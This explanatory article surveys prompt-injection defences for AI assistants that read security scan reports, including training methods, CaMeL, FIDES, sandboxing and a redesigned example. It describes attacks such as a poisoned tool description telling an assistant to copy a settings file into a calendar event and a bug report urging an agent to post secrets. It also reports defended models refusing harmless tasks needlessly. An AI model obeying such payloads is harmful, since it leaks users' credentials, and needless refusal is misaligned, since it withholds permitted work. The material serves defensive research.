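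Parsing works well for some tasks involving scan reports. A severity score must be a number up to 10, a line number must be a whole number, and a rule code must be on the scanner's list. An assistant that only counts the findings or sorts them by severity needs no other data. But data in the right format can still be false. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment. If the attacker has planted a different address, it passes every check, and the agent calls no unauthorised tool.

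### When the injected text is the evidence

A filter can remove an injected instruction from an email assistant's input without losing anything useful, but in a scan report on tool poisoning the injected instruction is the finding, so filtering it out would remove what the scanner was meant to report.

Suppose the developer's software applies the second step of the parsing defence to the add_event finding. A model reads the tool's description and tries to open the settings file. The software detects the attempt and removes the words that caused it. The assistant then receives a finding that add_event is poisoned, with an ordinary description of a calendar tool as the evidence. It could reasonably tell the developer that the scanner had raised a false alarm.

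Line 40 of the configuration file is a milder case, because the finding there is the exposed password. A filter could delete the attacker's comment and leave the password, so the assistant could still explain the problem and recommend a fix. But the developer would not learn that somebody had planted instructions in the project.

Zhong and colleagues describe a version of this conflict for ordinary applications. A detector that blocks the text also stops the user's task, while a defence that silently neutralises the attack leaves the user unaware of it. A filter on scan results could leave a note saying that it had removed an instruction, with the file and line number. The note would warn the developer but wouldn't explain what the instruction was for, so a person or a model would have to read the original if the developer asked.

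### Training the model to prefer the user's task

Training is meant to change how the model handles the report, and it leaves the report itself intact. Much of the later work follows the approach of StruQ (short for structured queries). Software puts untrusted text in a message type reserved for data. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples with injected instructions, so that it learns to follow only the instructions in trusted messages. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, StruQ reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 67.1% to 0.3%.

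*SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of replies. In one example from a successor, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good reply is an omelette recipe and the bad reply is a history of yoga. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( P_new(good) / P_old(good) ) − log( P_new(bad) / P_old(bad) ) ] )

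P_new is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply when it reads the injected text, and P_old is the probability that the original model gives to the same reply. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model being trained has to stay to the original. The loss falls as training makes the good reply more likely relative to the bad one.

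*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign's training method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read, even when that was the user's request, because SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data.

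Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning and used the original model's replies as training examples. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded. In a separate test, an attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective wording still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

### Shortcuts in place of roles

Ignoring the last instruction is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model learns an easy rule that fits its training examples but isn't the one its developers wanted. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, looked for such rules. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to respect the instruction hierarchy, gave it system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests, and then added a line telling it to ignore those limits. The model refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user's message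 and 99.2% when it was in the system message, where the line had full authority. Without the fine-tuning, it refused 100% and 74% of the time.

The trained model had apparently learned to resist that kind of sentence whoever wrote it. The test was odd, since the system prompt set a limit and then cancelled it, but the researchers found the same problem in a cleaner test. They trained Llama 3 on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could pass for either data or an instruction. When they then swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the answers hardly changed. The model was identifying instructions by the type of task they described, such as checking grammar.

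Adding swapped examples to the training data largely removed this shortcut but exposed another, in which the model treated whatever came first in the context as the instruction. When Wang and colleagues put general sentences before the real task, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, its accuracy in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the numbers that encode each token's position in the sequence had a similar effect. Commercial assistants often have long system prompts, so the rule that applies to a scan report may be far from the beginning.

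### Labelling every token

Fixing shortcuts one at a time could go on forever, so Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the correct signal. They trained the model with a gap of several hundred in the position numbers between the system message and the user's text. In one test, Llama trained on the first training set resisted 62% of attempts to extract the system prompt, up from 33% without the gap. Resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%, and resistance to another kind of attack fell from 90% to 85%.

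ASIDE labels each token as data or not data in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. If the token is data, ASIDE splits the list into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). An attacker can't change the label by writing different words, because software sets the rotation.

Zverev and colleagues trained several models this way on ordinary examples that included no attacks. Their separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of conventionally trained models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections into text, and from 15.3% to 8.8% on one set of injections into code. On a harder set it fell only from 45% to 36%. Clear labels evidently help, but models still have to learn how to treat the labelled text.

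The method has an advantage over role tags for scan reports because software could rotate only the tokens of a quoted snippet and leave the scanner maker's advice unchanged, while a tag covers the whole message. Zverev and colleagues mention further rotations for more levels of trust, but leave them to future work. Someone would still have to build a way to carry the field names from the scanner to the model.

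### Training against stronger attacks

Two methods from 2026 improve on the training itself. Preference training judges a reply as a whole, which is awkward when the model answers the user and then obeys the attacker in its last sentence. SecOPD, the method of Peng and colleagues, scores every token separately. The model in training writes a reply to the injected text, and the original model calculates how likely each token would have been if it had read the clean text:

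token score = log P_old(token | clean text) − log P_new(token | injected text)

Both probabilities also depend on the reply so far. A positive score encourages the token and a negative score discourages it. The last sentence therefore gets a negative score without penalizing the rest of the answer.

Peng and colleagues tested the defended models with PISmith, an attack that trains a separate model to write injections against each one. With ten attempts per case, it succeeded in 94.0% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. SecOPD matched the undefended model's average score on ordinary tasks.

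Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, make two other changes. They train on stronger attacks, letting a second model try up to 240 versions of each injection and keeping the best. They also correct a flaw in the preference formula. P_old there is the original model's response to the injected text, so staying close to it means staying close to a model that obeys attackers. SecPO compares the new model with an ideal one instead, whose replies follow this rule:

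P_ideal(reply | injected text) = P_old(reply | clean text)

The original model and the clean text are both available during training, so nobody has to build the ideal model. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
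| PISmith, 10 attempts per case | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign appeared nearly safe against fixed attacks, but against an attacker who kept trying, it was barely better than having no defence. SecPO's improvement is large and did not measurably reduce usefulness. However, its 8.8% attack success rate comes from seven successes in only 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. SecPO's developers also ran the attacks themselves, though they used methods not included in its training.

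Lower success rates make an attack more expensive. In these tests, the average cost of finding a successful injection rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost might deter an attacker with many unrelated targets that each need their own wording, but it is trivial for someone who plants one payload in a popular library.

Chen and colleagues don't consider the problem solved, and they found that security measures make some commercial models refuse requests needlessly. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the undefended Qwen model, which is far smaller.

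### Ignoring an instruction and analysing it

SecPO's rule defines the right reply as the one the model would have given without the injection. That is what a user wants from a summary of product reviews. For the add_event finding, the rule has the same flaw as deleting the evidence, because without the injection the description belongs to a harmless calendar tool. Peng and colleagues report that SecOPD encourages a model to reason and answer as if there were no injection. The model's reasoning then doesn't mention the attack, which could also hamper a monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of trouble.

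Chen and colleagues distinguish three possible aims for a defence. A model could ignore injected content, process it as data without obeying it, or follow an instruction in the data only when it agrees with the user's request. SecPO trains models to ignore injected content. An assistant that explains a scan report has to process the content as data. Fixing the findings comes close to the third aim, because the developer wants the assistant to follow the scanner's advice but not the attacker's. The researchers think different training examples could make models better at processing injected content without obeying it, and they call the third aim an open problem.

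A model trained to disregard instructions can still discuss them. When asked to rewrite commands in other words without carrying them out, the trained 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to describe a payload. But the models in that test were told to work on the command, whereas a developer who asks about forty findings doesn't know which of them contains a command.

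The attacks that still beat SecPO would also fit easily into a scan report. In many of them, the injected text presents an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. A file in the project listed a further requirement for the tests to pass: writing and running a helper program that used a weak method of scrambling data. The agent repaired the installation and also wrote and ran the helper. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, and in those cases a developer who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

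Chen and colleagues expect attackers to switch to text that contains no instructions. A false bug report could describe a fault in a way that leads the agent to install the attacker's package without being told to. A classifier, or a model trained to ignore injected instructions, would then have no command to reject.

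## Keeping untrusted findings away from decisions about actions

Ordinary software around the model decides which tool calls go through, so it can prevent harm even from text that contains no command. Defences of this kind assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. Unless a trusted party approves, they let untrusted text influence only what the assistant says about that text, not which actions it takes or the arguments it uses (the inputs to a tool call, such as the recipient of an email).

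Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar rule for agents. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The agent's output also shouldn't create a risk later, for example by including a link that leaks data. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can meet this standard, so their designs give up some tasks.

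### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the process runs as follows:

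1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name, VAR1. The privileged model learns the name but doesn't receive the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

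If the email contains an order to delete the user's messages, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. It may write a bad summary or repeat the order, but the privileged model never receives the summary. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the reply is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

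The pattern treats everything from the user as trusted, so it fails if the user pastes in an attacker's text, as the developer in the add_event example did with the scan report. An assistant built this way would have to fetch the report itself, or give the user a separate place to attach it.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Later adding even one feature that forwards text from the quarantined model to the privileged one would undo the protection.

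### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions better than it protects their arguments. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that a Google DeepMind paper identified in this pattern. In the example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

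Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced CaMeL to fix this. The privileged model uses only the user's request to write its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

Suppose the user wants to send Bob a reminder, and his address is in the latest email. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and calls the sending tool. The interpreter records that the email came from outside and that the address came from the email. The email's wording doesn't change this record, however persuasive it is. A rule for the sending tool accepts only trusted recipients, so the interpreter asks the user before sending to an unfamiliar address.

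Extracting data is easier than planning, so CaMeL also allows a company to use a small quarantined model on its own machines. This would suit scan reports, which often quote passwords and internal addresses, because the provider of the larger model would never receive the quoted text.

Debenedetti and colleagues don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and frequent questions to the user bring back approval fatigue.

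### Information-flow control

CaMeL's record of origins is a form of information-flow control, an older security technique in which software labels data and checks the labels before acting on it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, or who could have written it. A confidentiality label records who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, it works out the new labels like this:

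possible writers = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

permitted readers = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to know them yet. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, where ∩ means only the people on both lists. The software therefore won't send the reply to Marco without asking. This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent.

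FIDES applies two main rules. A tool call with consequences can go ahead only if trusted data determined both the call and its arguments. A call that sends information can go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for instance by letting web search results affect the text of a message but not its recipient.

Alone, these rules would make an agent nearly useless for scan reports, because a model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context. One untrusted finding would block every later call that had consequences. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted values in named variables, as Willison's controller does, and leaves the trusted parts of the same result visible to the model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-model pattern.

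Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text. FIDES can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice from eight options carries three, while free text has no fixed limit. A rule can let a yes-or-no answer affect an action but block free text from doing so. An attacker may be able to make the yes-or-no answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

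Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks. The task figures are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack, and the last column shows the number of successful injections in separate runs.

| Set-up | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
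| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted text recovered some of the lost tasks. On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same rules, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. Without the rules, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES because the planning model could open the hidden variables.

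The zeros depend partly on what counts as an injection. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them after inspecting them. Among the cases they excluded were attacks that change the wording of an answer without changing the plan or leaking anything. In a scan report, such an attack could produce a false explanation.

Labelling was also easier in the test than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to work out which fields an outsider could write to.

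### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways of limiting an agent, including the dual-model pattern. CaMeL is an example of another, code-then-execute.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never reads their results | Nothing, if the attacker can write only in the results |
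| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Arguments that depend on the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each item and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that item |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text for a model that has them | Whatever the first model extracts or writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the data | Values that pass through the program |
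| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's text from the context once it has led to an action | The action chosen before the text was removed |

If one model reads all forty findings in a scan report, a payload in one finding can make the model leave out another. Map-reduce prevents this by giving each finding to a separate model and using an ordinary program to assemble the results. The developer still gets forty entries, and a payload can affect only the entry for its own finding.

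Context-minimisation is meant to counter attacks in the user's own message, including those in text the user has pasted by mistake. It could help with a pasted scan report, but only if the first action, taken while the whole message is still in the context, is harmless.

### Newer models and teams of agents

Stronger models lose less usefulness under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models in systems where one agent gives work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

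CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Nearly all the improvement came from the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the rates without CaMeL were already 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so GPT-5.5 might do worse against an attacker who adapts. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about arguments, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

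The remaining 0.2% came from a weakness in how the agents communicated. In one demonstration, a user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. One agent reads the database, which contains an injected instruction. A coordinating agent has the result summarised and puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. Since the third agent treats the coordinator as its user, it reads the attacker's instruction as part of a trusted request and emails the data to an outsider as well as the colleague. Each agent runs CaMeL, but the text loses its untrusted label when it passes between them. A coding agent that trusts another agent's recommended fix, as in the attack through Sentry's Seer, has the same problem.

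Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by dividing each request between agents into instructions and data. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the data keeps its labels. After this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Small models can't reliably write the plans or rules that such defences need. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The programs they wrote for CaMeL failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. For three other defences, 11 to 14 of the 15 models wrote rules or plans that let attacks through.

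CapLite takes its rules from the tool definitions instead. Before the agent reads any tool result, CapLite decides whether to allow each call that changes something, and it allows only those where the user's request states whom or what the call will affect. Under this rule, an assistant could carry out "remove the calendar server" but not "fix what you can", which doesn't name anything to change. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Under attack, the agents completed only 29.0% of their tasks, about the same as with CaMeL (27.2%), but they used less than a fifth as many tokens.

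The defence also has to suit the tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a check on shell commands modelled on CaMeL and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which left out most of CaMeL. One likely reason is that a shell can do almost anything, and working out what an arbitrary command will do is harder than checking the recipient of an email.

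### Labels in working products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The attacker files a public report about a build failure, claims in it that a maintainer has authorised access to the project's secrets, and asks the agent to read a settings file and post the contents as a reply.

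In the example, the model reads the report and treats it as true. The software lets the model open the settings file but labels the contents private. The tool that posts comments accepts only public content, so the software blocks the model's next call, or asks the user about it if the developer has chosen that option. The tool that writes files accepts nothing influenced by untrusted text, so the attacker couldn't have used it to change the project either. By default, FIDES also keeps the text of the bug report from the main model.

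Microsoft lists some serious limitations. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats it as trusted and public, so an unlabelled scanner's output would bypass the checks on untrusted text. Once the main model has read untrusted text, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

Even a careful trust label can cover too much. Microsoft and GitHub have added optional labels to GitHub's MCP server that mark content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. This is a reasonable shortcut for bug reports, but a private project can contain library code written by strangers. The label would then mark the attacker's comment in line 40 of the configuration file as trusted.

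Labels on individual fields would be better. Microsoft's prototype puts labels in the general metadata of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where they can apply to part of a result. A scanner could use them to mark its rule code as trusted and the quoted snippet as untrusted. Such labels had no agreed standard in March 2026, when an MCP proposal by GitHub and OpenAI staff for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft.

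Google's Chrome browser uses a looser form of separation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the planning model reads web pages, but a second model checks each action it proposes. The second model sees only a description of the action, with no unfiltered page text, and rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. This second model can still make mistakes. In the add_event case, it could probably catch the theft only when the planning model proposes the calendar event, as with a developer answering approval prompts.

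### Limits on what the agent can reach

Other limits reduce the damage if the separation fails. PortSwigger recommends giving AI-driven scanners test accounts that share no permissions with real administrators, and only the access the current test needs. The website being tested should enforce these limits itself, since an attacker may have fooled the scanner's model. A scanner logged in as an ordinary test user then can't delete other users, even if it follows instructions an attacker left in a blog comment.

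GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on software projects, combines several such limits. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent works in an isolated container with read-only access to GitHub and no passwords or access keys. A firewall restricts its internet connections. Separate programs hold the keys for the language model and the MCP servers and make authenticated requests on the agent's behalf.

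The agent can only propose changes. After it stops, other software checks that the project's owner allows each type of change, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and web addresses. A separate job with its own narrow permissions then applies what remains, as GitHub explains on the product's website. An agent that obeyed the payload in line 40 would have no GitHub keys to steal, and the firewall would block a connection to an unapproved address. But if the file contains a working password, the agent can still read it.

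The checks don't establish whether a permitted change is good. For example, a misled agent could propose deleting a security test, and the proposal would contain no secret or web address for the checks to remove.

What the model can display on screen should also be limited. Google closed one route of attack by removing clickable links from its log summaries. Willison's rules for a model that reads untrusted text alongside private data also forbid images from outside addresses, because loading them can leak data.

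Approval prompts can also be more informative. An ordinary prompt shows only the command. Microsoft suggests showing where the untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to information. In Agentjacking, a prompt to run a package could have shown the developer that the package's name came from an error report that anyone on the internet could have submitted.

### The add_event case redesigned

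The software can combine these methods to handle the add_event report without giving the attacker's text to a model that has tools. The scanner outputs a record with three fixed fields: a tool identifier, a rule code and a severity. It also outputs the quoted description, which the software stores separately under a reference number.

The identifier has to be a number that the scanner assigns. The server's owner chose the name "add_event" and could have put an instruction there instead, so the name belongs with the quoted text.

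The planning model receives the developer's request and the fixed fields. Its tool list must leave out the calendar server, because otherwise the server's poisoned tool description would enter the context. CaMeL and FIDES wouldn't prevent this, since both treat tool descriptions as trusted.

A second model, with no tools, reads and explains the description. The software shows this explanation and the original description to the developer as plain text, with no links, images or formatting, and marks the description as a quotation from the calendar server. The planning model never receives either text.

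Repairs come from a fixed list based on the rule code. For E001, Invariant Labs' code for a prompt injection in a tool description, the listed repair is to disconnect the server that provides the tool. For W001, which covers merely suspicious words, the only option is a review. If the developer approves the disconnection, an ordinary program looks up the identifier and deletes that server's entry from the configuration file.

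The payload is an instruction for an assistant to read the settings file and copy it into a calendar event. The table shows what happens to the payload at each stage of the new design.

| Stage | What it receives | What the payload can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The tool's description | Escape detection, if the wording is subtle enough |
| Storage | The quoted description | Nothing |
| Planning model | The request, identifier, rule code and severity | Nothing, because the description is absent |
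| Explaining model | The description and the scanner's help text | Make the explanation false |
| Developer's screen | The explanation and the quotation | Mislead the developer |
| Repair program | The identifier, the rule code and the developer's approval | Nothing |

Even if the explaining model follows the payload's instructions completely, it has no tool for opening the settings file and can only produce text. Only the repair program opens that file, so the access keys never enter a model's context.

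The approval prompt can also state that the repair will disconnect one server, that rule E001 led to the suggestion, and that no text from the server influenced the choice. A developer who wants a different action has to request it in their own words, because a button that turned the explanation into a new request would send the attacker's text to the planning model as though it came from the developer.

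### Findings that don't fit the list

A fixed list works for add_event because disconnecting a server is nearly always a safe response to a poisoned tool. But many findings have no standard repair. Fixing a flaw in a program requires writing new code after reading the surrounding code, which may contain an attacker's comments.

A model without tools could write the new code, but the code is untrusted because the attacker may have influenced the model. Testing it requires running it in a sandbox with no access keys or outside connections, and a developer then has to review the change before it goes into the project. This follows the principle, because a trusted party approves the action, but it gives much of the work back to the person who wanted help. A new kind of finding has the same problem until somebody writes a rule and a repair for it.

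Some plans also have to depend on the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's task failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any results, so it couldn't add a step when a tool's output showed that one was needed. Costa and colleagues classed over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks as dependent on data in this way. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks these on purpose. A developer who asks an assistant to follow a scanner's advice makes a similar request, although the scanner maker's own advice could carry a trusted label.

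A plan can include a branch for each likely result, but untrusted data may then determine which branch the program takes. Suppose the program closes a finding whenever the explaining model answers "false alarm". An attacker who gets the model to give that answer can hide a real threat without making the program depart from its plan. Closing a finding should therefore need approval, as a repair does.

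Branches can also make the labels unreliable. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and others showing that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes labels a value as trusted even though untrusted data decided which branch set it. Fixing the interpreter would solve that problem. FIDES is limited by design, because it tracks data copied into a tool call but not what an outsider could infer from the order of the calls.

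Finally, even when the models are separated, false evidence in an explanation can still persuade the developer, who has the access that the explaining model lacks. In an example from Willison, a model encodes private data and asks the user to paste it into a website in return for a picture of a monkey. An attacker could disguise a similar request as part of a repair.

The screen can make this harder by showing the scanner's verdict above the explanation and keeping the two separate. The software can also disconnect the calendar server when the scanner reports E001 and leave it off until the developer turns it back on. False alarms would interrupt the developer's access to the calendar, but a developer who believed the explanation would have to reconnect the server deliberately, with the warning still on the screen.
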